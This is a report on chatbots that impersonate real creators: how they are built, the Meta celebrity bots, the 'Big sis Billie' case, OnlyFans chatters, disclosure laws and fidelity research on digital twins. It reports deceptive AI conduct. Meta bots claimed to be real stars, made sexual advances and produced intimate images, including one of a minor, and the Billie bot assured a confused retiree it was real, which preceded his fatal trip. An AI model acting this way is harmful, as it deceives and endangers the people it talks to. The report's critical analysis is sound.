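# Consent, fidelity and harm when chatbots impersonate real creators to their fans

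## What persona bots are and how they are made

A persona bot is a chatbot that presents itself as a particular real person or speaks in that person's name. One example is Lennybot, the AI double of Lenny Rachitsky, a product-management podcaster whose newsletter goes out to over 1.2 million people. In The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the reporter Sarah Kessler describes calling it for advice on starting a peanut brittle company. In a voice much like Rachitsky's, the bot asked who her target customer was. When she said children, it replied that she was really selling to their parents. Kessler had no such company and was calling as a journalist, but Rachitsky's followers get the same bot when they call. It has about 100 conversations a day.

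Rachitsky is a creator, which here means any real person with an audience, such as an influencer, actor, musician, athlete, writer or teacher. He set Lennybot up himself, so it is authorised. A persona bot is unauthorised if its subject never agreed to it.

This definition depends on how a bot presents itself, so it is broader than some in the research literature. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "clone" for a system that draws on data from the person it represents, responds to new messages as that person would, and interacts with people through a social platform. Many bots that carry a celebrity's name would not qualify, because the fans who made them supplied little beyond the name. This report includes them because they still answer as the celebrity.

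### How to build one

Almost every persona bot is built on a general-purpose language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. The builder adds layers on top, though few bots have every kind. The combination determines how much of an answer comes from the person rather than the model.

An authorised bot usually starts with the person's own material. Delphi, the start-up whose tool Rachitsky used, takes writing such as blog posts and PDFs, and recordings such as webinars. According to Laptop Mag's *Turn yourself into the next ChatGPT with Meta's new AI Studio tool*, Meta's equivalent draws on a creator's posts, comments, Stories, Threads posts and Reels. For people who have published too little, Delphi's Interview Mode asks structured questions about their beliefs, values, experiences and personality. All of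 this material comes from the person, and most of it is what they chose to make public. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, also gave his double internal communications from the start, along with his interviews and public writing. He built it as a writing assistant and only later opened it to his employees.

The maker then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model which character to play and which limits to keep. In early 2024, Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to make clones of six ordinary social media users, not creators, and had three friends of each person try the result. They published the full prompt they wrote, which consists of a few sentences and a set of the person's real conversations. It tells the model that it is the person and should copy the talking style in those conversations. It also tells the model to keep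 its answers short, close to the person's own average length, and to introduce itself by the person's name only when someone asks. On subjects the conversations don't cover, the model draws on its general training, which for a famous person will include material about them from the internet.

On Character.AI, a site where users make chatbots for one another, users write the prompt by filling in a form, and the site feeds their entries into an underlying language model. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a name and a greeting are required, while a tagline, a description and a longer "definition" are optional. The definition can run to 32,000 characters, enough for a detailed portrait, but few users seem to write one. Lee and Joseph (2025) collected about three million of the site's characters for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built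 Chatbots on Character.AI*. Only 4% showed a definition, and 33% showed a long description, which is limited to 500 characters. Those shares cover fictional characters as well as real people. If bots of real people are similar to the rest, most take little more than a name and a reputation from the person, and the model supplies nearly everything else.

A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, gave his double about two million words, far more than is practical to send with every question. The usual solution is retrieval. Software splits the archive into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each question the same way, finds the handful of passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt for the model to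 use in its reply.

With retrieval, the bot draws on the creator's own passages, but the software selects them, joins them and words the answer. In the peanut brittle call, the distinction between the people who use a product and the people who pay for it may well come from Rachitsky's archive, but its application to candy almost certainly does not. When nothing in the archive fits a question, the builder can have the bot decline, pass the question to a human, or answer from the model's general knowledge. In the last case, the fan gets generic advice under the creator's name, perhaps with no sign that the source has changed.

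Delphi claims to do more than look up passages. Sequoia Capital's *Delphi’s Dara Ladjevardian* credits the company's founder with an "adaptive temporal knowledge graph" that captures how a person thinks and reasons. The term roughly means a web of linked ideas that changes as new material comes in. Sequoia led an investment round in Delphi in 2025, so this account is best read as a description of what Delphi aims to do.

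Fine-tuning, unlike prompting and retrieval, changes the model itself. The builder continues the model's training on the person's work, for instance on pairs of questions and the person's real answers, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the person's typical phrasing becomes more probable. This works well for imitating a person's manner but poorly for storing facts, because the model has no passage to consult or cite, and removing one text generally means training again. It is hard to tell how many commercial persona bots are fine-tuned, because people use the word "train" loosely. The Straits Times reported that Allaire "trained" his double, but he built it using Claude, Anthropic's general model, and feeding documents to an existing model need not change it.

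For a bot that talks, the builder adds voice cloning. A speech model trained on many speakers extracts what is distinctive about one person's voice from recordings, and can then read any text aloud in that voice. The speech model reproduces the person's timbre and accent and sets the stress in sentences written by the language model, so a caller hears a familiar voice say words that its owner may never have spoken. Companies such as HeyGen and Synthesia do the same for a face on video.

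The last parts of a persona bot are its filters and memory. Some filters come with the general model, which its makers have trained to refuse certain requests whichever persona it plays. The platform can add others. Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI used keywords to screen the text creators entered for slurs and profanity, but did so inconsistently. If the bot is authorised, the real creator can also add filters, such as a list of topics to avoid. The bot's memory comes from the fan. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh guide for families, explains that characters on the site retain information from recent chats and that users can pick facts for them to keep permanently. The bot may therefore recall a fan's sick parent or exam result that the creator has never heard of.

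### Who makes them

Some creators make their own bots, and Delphi is the clearest current example of a service for doing so. It was still operating this way in June 2026, when Kessler called Lennybot. Fast Company (2025) listed among its users the wellness coach Koya Webb, the sex therapist Vanessa Marin and the bodybuilder, actor and former governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, and noted that most of them already had substantial followings. Fans type or call, and a creator can switch on video. Delphi's *Getting Started* describes a studio in which the creator edits the bot's profile, knowledge and voice, monitors its conversations, schedules broadcasts and sets up paid products. Delphi (2024) stated that users could clone only themselves or people who had given explicit permission, and that its staff checked every new user by hand against a photograph of the user holding an ID.

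Meta's AI Studio offered much the same thing inside Instagram. When it launched in the United States in July 2024, anyone could invent an AI character, and a creator could set up an AI "as an extension of themselves" to answer common direct messages and replies to Stories (Meta, 2024). The creator chose which Instagram content the AI drew on, which topics it avoided, which links it shared and who received automatic replies, and could turn those replies on or off. Meta labelled the responses as AI. On 10 August 2026 Meta announced that people could no longer create or edit AI characters in AI Studio, though existing characters would stay active and move to newer model infrastructure. The notice does not mention creators' AIs separately, so it is unclear whether creators can still change how their own AIs are set up. Meta had already announced a worldwide pause in teenagers' access to AI characters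 that January (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*).

In other cases a company makes and sells the bot with the creator's agreement. In October 2026 the OnlyFans performer Lily Phillips launched an AI double, apparently with OhChat, a company that sells AI versions of adult performers. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) reports that fans can buy explicit chats, photos, videos and live camera calls from it. Phillips calls the twin an extension of herself, not a replacement. The format dates back at least to 2023, when CarynAI, a voice clone of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, cost a dollar a minute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands chatted with this AI ‘virtual girlfriend.’ Then things got even weirder*. This arrangement is hard to separate from a creator's own bot, since Delphi is also a company and Rachitsky has become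 an adviser to it. In practice, the important distinction is who writes the instructions and who can change them.

Companies have also put real people's names on chatbots and similar tools without asking them. The best-known cases are Meta's unauthorised celebrity bots and Grammarly's Expert Review, which attached the names of real writers and scholars to machine-written advice. No equally clear example seems to be openly on sale in late 2026, though small operators would be easy to miss. Legal risk may explain the absence as much as restraint does.

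Fans also make bots of the people they follow. Researchers have studied these mainly on Character.AI. In Lee and Joseph's data, gathered between July 2024 and January 2025, characters linked to real people accounted for about 2.2 billion chats, roughly a tenth of all chats with characters from any identifiable fandom. Members of K-pop groups made up 6.6% of fandom chats, individual celebrities, many of them YouTubers, 2.4%, and athletes 1.1%. The count is rough because the researchers relied on names in a character's title or greeting, so it includes some stories in which a real person merely appears. It may also miss some characters, because the researchers built their sample outward from the creators featured on the site's front page. Kieserman and colleagues, using data they collected in 2025, noticed that the site's index left out popular bots of real people such as Elon Musk.

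One bot in the sample casts Jungkook, a K-pop singer, as a chief executive and the user as his assistant. It had drawn about 25 million message exchanges. Its greeting is flirtatious and a little menacing. The singer's name is real, but the job, the office and the dialogue are invented.

Character.AI's guidelines ban characters that impersonate real people, including public figures, without permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, a third-party record of the guidelines. Yet the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company lists celebrity personas among its chatbots. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, found that the site had closed bots of figures such as Musk and Selena Gomez to users under 18, which suggests that adults could still use them. In October 2025, the company announced that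 it would cut minors off from its characters altogether, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, but adults can still use the site. The number of bots of real people that remain on it in late 2026 is uncertain because the published counts stop in August 2025.

### What sets them apart from similar technologies

Most of the traffic on Character.AI has nothing to do with real people. Animated series alone account for 39% of the fandom chats in Lee and Joseph's data, and the ten most-used characters include several anime and video game figures and a generic psychologist, but no celebrity. A bot of a fictional character can be untrue to a book or a series. It cannot misreport anybody's opinions, because the character has none outside the fiction. (Characters that an actor has made famous are a harder case, since the bot may borrow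 the actor's face or voice along with the role.)

The same goes for virtual influencers such as Shudu Gram and Milla Sofia, profiled in *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026). They have photographs, followers and supposed invitations to fashion shows, but none of them is a real person who could object to what they appear to endorse.

Deepfakes also imitate real people, but a deepfake video is normally a finished recording. Someone decides what the imitated person will appear to say, and every viewer sees the same thing. A persona bot composes a new reply for each fan, often in private, and nobody reads the reply before it is sent. Delphi (2024) makes a different distinction, in which a clone belongs to the person it represents and is under their control, while a deepfake normally lacks that person's consent and copies only their appearance. This distinction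 suits Delphi, which sells clones made with consent, but it combines the question of consent with the question of what is copied. A bot can reproduce someone's opinions in detail without permission, and a performer can license a video likeness that includes none of their opinions.

Bots of dead relatives are the closest to creator bots in how they are made. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes start-ups that build them from emails, photos and voice recordings, much as a creator's bot draws on posts and podcasts. But their users are family and friends who knew the person and can tell when a reply sounds wrong, while most fans have met the creator only through a screen. A living creator can also still contradict the bot.

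## When a chatbot counts as impersonating someone

A chatbot impersonates someone when it meets three conditions. It uses a real person's identity, such as their name, face or voice. It speaks to other people as that person, usually by saying "I". And it presents its words as that person's own.

Under this definition, a chatbot can impersonate someone who consented to it, although many people use the word as if it implied a lack of consent. The law firm Wiley, in *Is This Real?* (2026), mostly discusses AI impersonation as copying people without their permission. But fans who think they are chatting with a singer are mistaken whether or not the singer approved the bot. Consent matters a great deal to whether the bot wrongs the singer, which is a separate question. The bot also doesn't have to fool anyone to count as impersonating the singer, just as a forged signature is still a forgery if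 the bank notices it.

Taking words as someone's own can mean believing that the person wrote them (authorship) or that the person agrees with them (endorsement). People who call Lennybot presumably know that Rachitsky is not on the line, but many probably assume that he would give roughly the same advice. If he would, they have not been deceived, because impersonation is deceptive only when the belief it encourages is false.

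### What falls outside the definition

A parodist borrows a name and says "I", but wants the audience to notice that the words are the parodist's. Exaggeration usually does the job. The word "parody" on a profile does much less if the bot then behaves like the real thing. (Whether a parody has a defence in court is a separate legal matter.)

Quoting someone means reporting words they actually said or wrote, without pretending to be them. A retrieval bot that shows a fan a passage from a creator's newsletter, with its date, is quoting. It is impersonating the creator if it blends three passages into a new answer that begins "I think".

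Advice "inspired by" someone refers to that person by name but isn't written as if they were speaking. This distinction gives the person little protection, as Grammarly's Expert Review showed by putting real writers' names on machine-written advice. Even if such a tool never uses "I" to mean the writer, a reader may believe that the writer holds the opinion. This is misattribution rather than impersonation, but it can do the same damage.

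Ghostwriting is the most important exception, because so much of what creators publish is written with help. A politician who reads a speechwriter's draft, may change it, and then delivers it has adopted the words and is still the speaker. Allaire's double was a similar aid until he opened it to his employees, which made it a persona bot. The European Commission (2026) draws a similar line in its guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act. Providers need not disclose AI involvement in replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent, but the mere possibility of human review is not enough.

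Role play is harder to classify. The Character.AI bot of the singer Jungkook uses his name and speaks as him, but most users probably treat its office story as fan fiction they can talk to. If so, the bot does not invite them to take its words as his and therefore does not impersonate him, though he may still object to it for other reasons. It would become an impersonation if a user stepped out of the story to ask whether this was really Jungkook and the bot said yes.

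### Meta's celebrity bots

Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (August 2025) is probably the most detailed account of unauthorised persona bots on a major platform. It describes dozens of Meta chatbots that imitated stars including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez, and that people had shared on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters chatted with the bots as an ordinary user for several weeks, and they often insisted that they were the real actors and artists. They routinely made sexual advances and often suggested meeting in person. When asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of their namesakes in bathtubs or lingerie.

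Users had made many of the bots with Meta's chatbot-building tool. But a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two "parody" bots of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. When the tester told one of the Swift bots that he was single, it proposed a love story between him and "a certain blonde singer". The Swift bots also invited him to Swift's Nashville home and her tour bus.

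Meta said the employee's bots were part of product testing. Their counters showed more than 10 million interactions in total. That figure counts interactions rather than people, and covers all the bots she had made, including a dominatrix and a "Roman Empire Simulator". Nobody outside Meta seems to know how many people talked to the celebrity bots.

Users had also been able to make public bots of child celebrities, including Walker Scobell, a film actor who was then 16. When the tester asked that bot for a picture of him at the beach, it generated a lifelike shirtless image.

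Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company's tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any images of the children. He blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of Meta's policies. Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but Stone said the celebrity characters were acceptable as long as they were labelled as parody, which some were not. Meta removed the employee's bots soon after Reuters began testing them, and deleted about a dozen celebrity bots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story appeared. Stone would not comment on those deletions.

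Stone's test depends on the label, whereas the definition above depends on everything the fan sees and hears. A bot that uses Swift's name and face, claims to be her and offers to meet a fan at her house satisfies all three conditions, regardless of the label on its profile. It clearly invites the fan to take its words as hers. Nothing that Reuters quotes from the "parody" bots makes fun of Swift or comments on her.

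The Reuters investigation used the words "often" and "routinely" without giving rates, and its tester sometimes asked for the content he received. The story is good evidence of what the bots would say, but because the tester knew he was talking to a bot, it provides no evidence of how many fans believed them. The fans whose beliefs matter most may be rare. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, worried about fans who become romantically attached to such a bot, since stalkers already threaten many stars.

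### Big sis Billie

At least one person believed a Meta bot that claimed to be real, though it was not a bot of a celebrity. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. In March 2025 he began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with a bot called "Big sis Billie", which turned the conversation romantic and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It also gave him an address in New York and a door code. On the evening of 25 March, despite his family's many attempts to stop him, he hurried to catch a train. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head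 and neck, and died three days later.

Some accounts loosely connect this bot with the influencer Kendall Jenner. In autumn 2023 Meta launched 28 AI characters, many of them affiliated with celebrities. One was "Billie", a supportive older sister made in collaboration with Jenner, who lent it her likeness and promoted it. Meta deleted these characters in less than a year but kept a variant of Billie on Messenger. The variant opened conversations with the same words as the original, but its picture was a stylised image of a different dark-haired woman. Meta said that the variant was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

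On this narrow point Meta seems to be right. The 2023 character had Jenner's face but spoke as Billie. The later one had neither her face nor her name, and nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that Wongbandue thought he was writing to Jenner. The bot pretended to be human but not to be a specific person. Persona bots that claim to be real also pretend to be human, but they do it under a famous person's name.

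Horwitz obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages, and found no restriction on bots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found Big sis Billie and other Meta characters still doing both.

### When someone else answers from the creator's account

When a bot replies from a creator's own account, the account is genuine and the creator has consented, but the creator is not writing the replies. Meta's AI Studio addressed this by labeling automatic replies as AI. Without such a label, the bot would deceive fans about who wrote the replies even if it matched the creator's opinions perfectly, because a direct message from a creator's account looks like it came from the creator. If the creator and the bot both answer messages, a general notice on the profile is not enough, because fans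 cannot tell from it who wrote each reply.

People have impersonated creators to their fans for much longer than chatbots have. On OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content, some creators hire agencies whose staff, called chatters, message fans in the creator's name. This practice meets every part of the definition except the use of software. Several subscribers have sued. In one class action, two former subscribers, M. Brunner and J. Fry, claimed that the site had defrauded them by letting agencies impersonate models, according to 404 Media's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking*.

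The case with the fullest public record is N.Z. v. Fenix, brought against the company that operates OnlyFans. *OnlyFans Lawsuit Alleges Subscribers Unknowingly Talk with Paid ‘Chatters’* dates the 127-page complaint to 29 July 2024. In *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*, the law professor Tushnet (2026) summarises the allegations. Agencies allegedly promise creators far more income without the work of talking to fans. Their chatters are said to follow scripts, as telemarketers do, and to use software that lets a whole team run one account. Fans allegedly send these chatters intimate messages, photographs and sometimes their full legal names without knowing the chatters exist.

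The subscribers have had limited success. The court dismissed their case in December 2025 but let them revise it, then ruled on the new version on 19 May 2026, which seems to be the latest decision. According to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026), the court permanently dismissed the racketeering and fraud claims and most of the contract claims. A claim against the agencies survived under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which restricts what video providers may disclose about their customers' viewing. The subscribers may also rewrite an unfair-competition claim against the agencies and two contract theories against OnlyFans.

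The fraud claims failed partly because the subscribers had not specified which false statements each had seen and relied on. Tushnet notes another reason: OnlyFans had explicitly disclosed the use of third parties. The court did not decide whether the chatters had misled anyone.

Under the ruling, Section 230, the US law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, did not protect OnlyFans from claims about its own promises of direct and authentic contact. A platform that advertises real access to creators but uses chatbots to reply to fans might also lack that protection. Goldman, in *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, expects many more lawsuits over undisclosed AI in conversations that people thought were with humans.

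Where a subscriber lives also matters, because OnlyFans' terms require disputes to be heard in English courts. The judge in N.Z. refused to enforce that clause against Californians but enforced it against three plaintiffs from elsewhere (Bloomberg Law, *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California*, 2025). In September 2025, a federal judge in Illinois sent another group of subscribers to the English courts (Bloomberg Law, *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds*, 2025).

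### Whether a label removes the deception

Companies that run persona bots often rely on disclosure. Stone's defence of the labelled parodies is one example. Another is Character.AI's response to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which it told Horwitz that it prominently informs users that its characters are not real people. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The fan sees the label.
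2. The fan understands it.
3. The fan keeps it in mind throughout the conversation.
4. The fan is not misled about anything else.

If all four premises are true, the bot has not deceived the fan. That conclusion follows from the premises, so the disagreement is about how often they are true. No experiment seems to have tested them on fans of a real creator's bot. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, which can show that a premise is sometimes false but not how often.

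Wongbandue's chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the bot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the bot's name throughout, in a smaller font. It is impossible to know whether he noticed them. Repeating the notice helps only if the repeats come often enough, because two people could easily exchange the entire transcript, about a thousand words, in under an hour.

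A user who notices a label may still misunderstand it. Billie's picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. A user had to work out that the mark authenticated the profile and didn't mean that a real woman was behind it. Some people may not know the term "AI" either. When Wongbandue's daughter looked at the messages and told her mother that Billie was an AI, her mother replied, "It's a what?" Labels on authorised bots are ambiguous even to people who know the term well. "AI" on a creator's account could mean that software drafts replies for the creator to check, or that the creator never sees them.

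Even a fan who has read and understood the label may stop believing it, especially if the bot contradicts it. The label is small and fixed, while the bot's claim to be real comes later, in reply to a direct question and in the voice of someone the fan likes. Wongbandue's repeated questions suggest that he had doubts, and the bot talked him out of them. His daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if the bot had not said it was real. She may well be right, although his confusion makes him a poor guide to how a typical fan would react. A company that relies on a label should at least stop its bot from contradicting the label, which is fairly inexpensive to do.

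Most adults who use these bots probably do know that they are talking to software. For them the argument works well on authorship. It does much less for endorsement, which is why the fourth premise looks like the weakest. A fan can know perfectly well that a program wrote the answer and still think that the creator approved the bot, checked its advice, or holds the opinion it gave. "AI" corrects none of these beliefs. On an authorised bot the creator's own promotion encourages them. When Lily Phillips calls her AI twin an extension of herself, she is telling fans that its words are in some sense hers. (Fans can also become attached to a bot they know is software, but that need not involve any false belief.)

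Researchers could test this by giving fans a clearly labelled bot that expresses a view the creator has never expressed, then asking the fans a week later what the creator thinks. If fans attributed the view to the creator while remembering that the bot was AI, they would have understood the label and still been misled about the creator's views.

A fuller label might work better. An unauthorised bot could carry a notice that the star had no part in it and did not say these things, though that would remove much of its appeal. A disclaimer also would not be a defence under the NO FAKES Act, a US federal bill. An honest label for an authorised bot is harder to write, because the creator may endorse only some of its answers. The most useful label would probably appear with each answer and show whether it was based on something the creator published or on the model's general knowledge.

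### Disclosure duties in force in late 2026

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the text of the act, requires an operator to give clear and conspicuous notice that a bot is artificial and not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. The operator must always tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI, and must by default remind them at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

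The act covers bots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so a flirtatious celebrity bot easily qualifies. A business adviser such as Lennybot might not, because the act exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) points out that the act doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway. New York and Maine also require disclosure, Horwitz reported, and in New York the bot must repeat it at least every three hours for all users, not only minors.

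In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider must design its chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly. The EU postponed other parts of the act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the date for the chatbot duty did not change. Providers must also mark their systems' output in machine-readable form, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

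Article 50 has a separate rule for deepfakes, which covers images, audio and video that resemble real people and would falsely seem authentic. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must label it visibly or audibly. The rule could cover a cloned voice or a video avatar, but it does not cover a text-only persona bot. The labelling duty also does not apply to a fan who makes deepfakes purely as a hobby, though the company providing the tool still has its own duties.

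These rules deal mainly with authorship. Neither SB 243 nor the chatbot rule in Article 50 requires a general notice of whether the creator agreed to the bot or shares its opinions. The closest requirement is in the European Commission's guidelines, under which AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The examples include agents that manage correspondence, so a bot that answers a creator's messages may well qualify, but it is less clear whether a bot that only chats would.

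The guidelines also treat mixed accounts sensibly, requiring disclosure for the specific replies that AI generates. But they exempt replies that humans review and send. On a site like OnlyFans, an agency's chatter could have AI draft each message, read it over and send it under the creator's name. As worded, the guidelines might not apply the chatbot duty to these messages, and the subscriber would not learn that software wrote them or that the creator never saw them.

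## How faithfully models reproduce a particular person

A persona bot has fidelity if its answers closely match what the creator has said, believes and values, and if it refuses to say what the creator would refuse to say. A fan who takes the bot's answer for the creator's own opinion is right only if the bot has enough fidelity. Hardly anyone has measured the fidelity of creator bots. Most of the evidence comes from studies that simulate ordinary people's survey answers. In a few experiments, models have imitated public figures, or private individuals whose friends judged the imitation.

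### Five kinds of fidelity

A bot can match a person in one respect and miss in another, so it helps to separate five kinds of fidelity:

- Style: the person's vocabulary, rhythm and jokes.
- Facts about the person: where they live, what they have done, and what they do and don't know.
- Stated opinions: what they have said they think about particular things.
- Underlying values: what they care about, and what they give up when two things they care about conflict.
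- Refusals: what they would decline to say, whether out of principle, privacy or lack of expertise.

A chatbot can reproduce a creator's style and opinions without the values that determine when she would voice them. Suppose a creator called Tilda Marsh reviews cheap camping gear on YouTube in short, dry sentences. She once called a £350 tent the best on the market, but she turns down sponsors because many of her viewers have little money and she doesn't want to push them into buying things. A fan tells her bot that his old tent leaks and that he has saved £400. In a perfect imitation of her delivery, the bot tells him to buy the £350 tent. The opinion is hers too, and the software may have retrieved it from a real review. But Marsh would have told him to spend £8 on seam sealer and keep the rest.

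Suppose the fan then asks whether he can go hillwalking with a chest infection. Marsh never gives medical advice, but the bot might answer, because the general model it runs on doesn't necessarily refuse the same questions she does. It might also decline a question that she would happily answer.

An archive contains far more evidence about style than about values or refusals. Every sentence has a style, but values show mainly in a person's choices, and a refusal often leaves no text. If Marsh has never discussed her divorce, her archive probably has no passage where she declines to. Fans are also much better at noticing a wrong tone than a wrong value, because they know how she talks but can only guess what she would have told a particular viewer.

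Researchers who test role-playing models make some of the same distinctions. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides the ability to imitate someone into six parts. Three concern what the person says (consistent opinions, memory and reasoning) and three how they say it (word choice, tone and sentence structure). *RoleMRC* (2025) grades whether a model stays within a character's knowledge separately from whether it sounds like the character. *PersonaArena* (2026) describes an earlier test that used psychological questionnaires to interview role-playing models and found that copying a character's language was not enough to reproduce the personality. None of these tests has a category for what a real person would choose not to say.

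### Which version of the person is the standard

Measuring how faithfully a chatbot reproduces a creator requires choosing what to compare it with, because the creator's public persona, private self and present opinions can all differ.

For most creator bots, the public persona is a reasonable standard of fidelity, since fans follow that persona and the archive records it. If Marsh secretly owns a £900 jacket, a bot that recommends cheap ones is still faithful to the Marsh her viewers know. Surveys measure something closer to the private person, because respondents are answering a researcher rather than performing for an audience. A digital twin that predicts someone's survey answers well might therefore do worse at predicting what they would say on camera, and vice versa.

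The date of a study matters too. In an early experiment, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a model now long out of date, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. They then asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%.

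One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". The model's answer was that we could build one, and that some existing robots already have beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts took this answer for Dennett's, and only five chose the one he had written.

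The experts' mistake was reasonable. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was known for the view that anything has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does, and he explicitly included chess machines. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but his later writing on the subject was a small part of his work. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025) that the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's body of work than Dennett's own answer.

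That may be so, but it is a poor defence for a persona bot. The model's answer could help a student who wants to know what Dennett's books imply, but it would have told someone who wanted to know what Dennett thought the opposite of the truth. A bot that says "I think" in the present tense encourages users to expect the person's current view. The same problem would arise for a podcaster who praised a diet for five years and dropped it last month, because the old episodes outnumber the new one. Schwitzgebel agrees that a builder could give recent texts more weight, though the results may become unstable if there is too little recent text. With retrieval, the bot could at least show the date of the passage it used.

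Models also seem bad at predicting how a person's views change over time. For *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), researchers built digital twins of 341 participants from demographic and personality data and took them through the stages of a study in which people's beliefs and social ties changed. The twins diverged systematically from the participants. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used a survey that followed the same people through the Covid-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date or what was happening at the time made little difference to how well they predicted people's answers. Both studies simulated ordinary people, but they give no reason to expect that a bot could infer a creator's current views from an old archive.

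### How researchers score a digital twin

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives data about one individual and answers as that individual. The usual score is individual-level accuracy. For a single question it is

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Researchers average the accuracy over people and questions.

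High scores on this measure are easier to get than they look. Suppose that people's true answers to some question are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a lazy twin answers 0.5 for everybody. Its errors run evenly from 0, for people in the middle, to 0.5, for people at either end, so the average error is 0.25. The range is 1, so the twin scores 0.75 without knowing anything about anyone. (This only illustrates the metric. Real answers are rarely spread so evenly, so 0.75 is not a baseline for any of the studies below.)

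Correlation gives no credit to twins that all answer a question the same way. For each question, researchers check whether people who gave higher answers than others also have twins that gave higher answers than other twins. The correlation is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in step with the people's, and about 0 if the twins' answers contain no information about who differs from whom.

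Richer data can also help digital twins rank people correctly without making their answers more accurate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of two people with similar demographics who rate how little control they feel over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with richer data might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still off by one point, but the twins with richer data put the two people in the right order.

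A third number, the human ceiling, reflects how consistently people repeat their own answers. Researchers ask the same people the same questions again, often two weeks later, and use the rate of agreement as a benchmark for the twin. Some then divide the twin's score by the ceiling, so a twin that matches 72% of answers from people who repeat 80% of them gets a relative accuracy of 90%. This figure doesn't show the floor, which is what a model could score without any personal data. A relative accuracy of 90% is impressive if the floor on the same scale is 40%, but much less so if it is 85%.

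### Twins of ordinary people

The first results were encouraging. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI agents of 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews and reported that the agents reached 85% of the human ceiling on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. A second project, Twin-2K-500, asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital twins built from their answers scored 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the ceiling.

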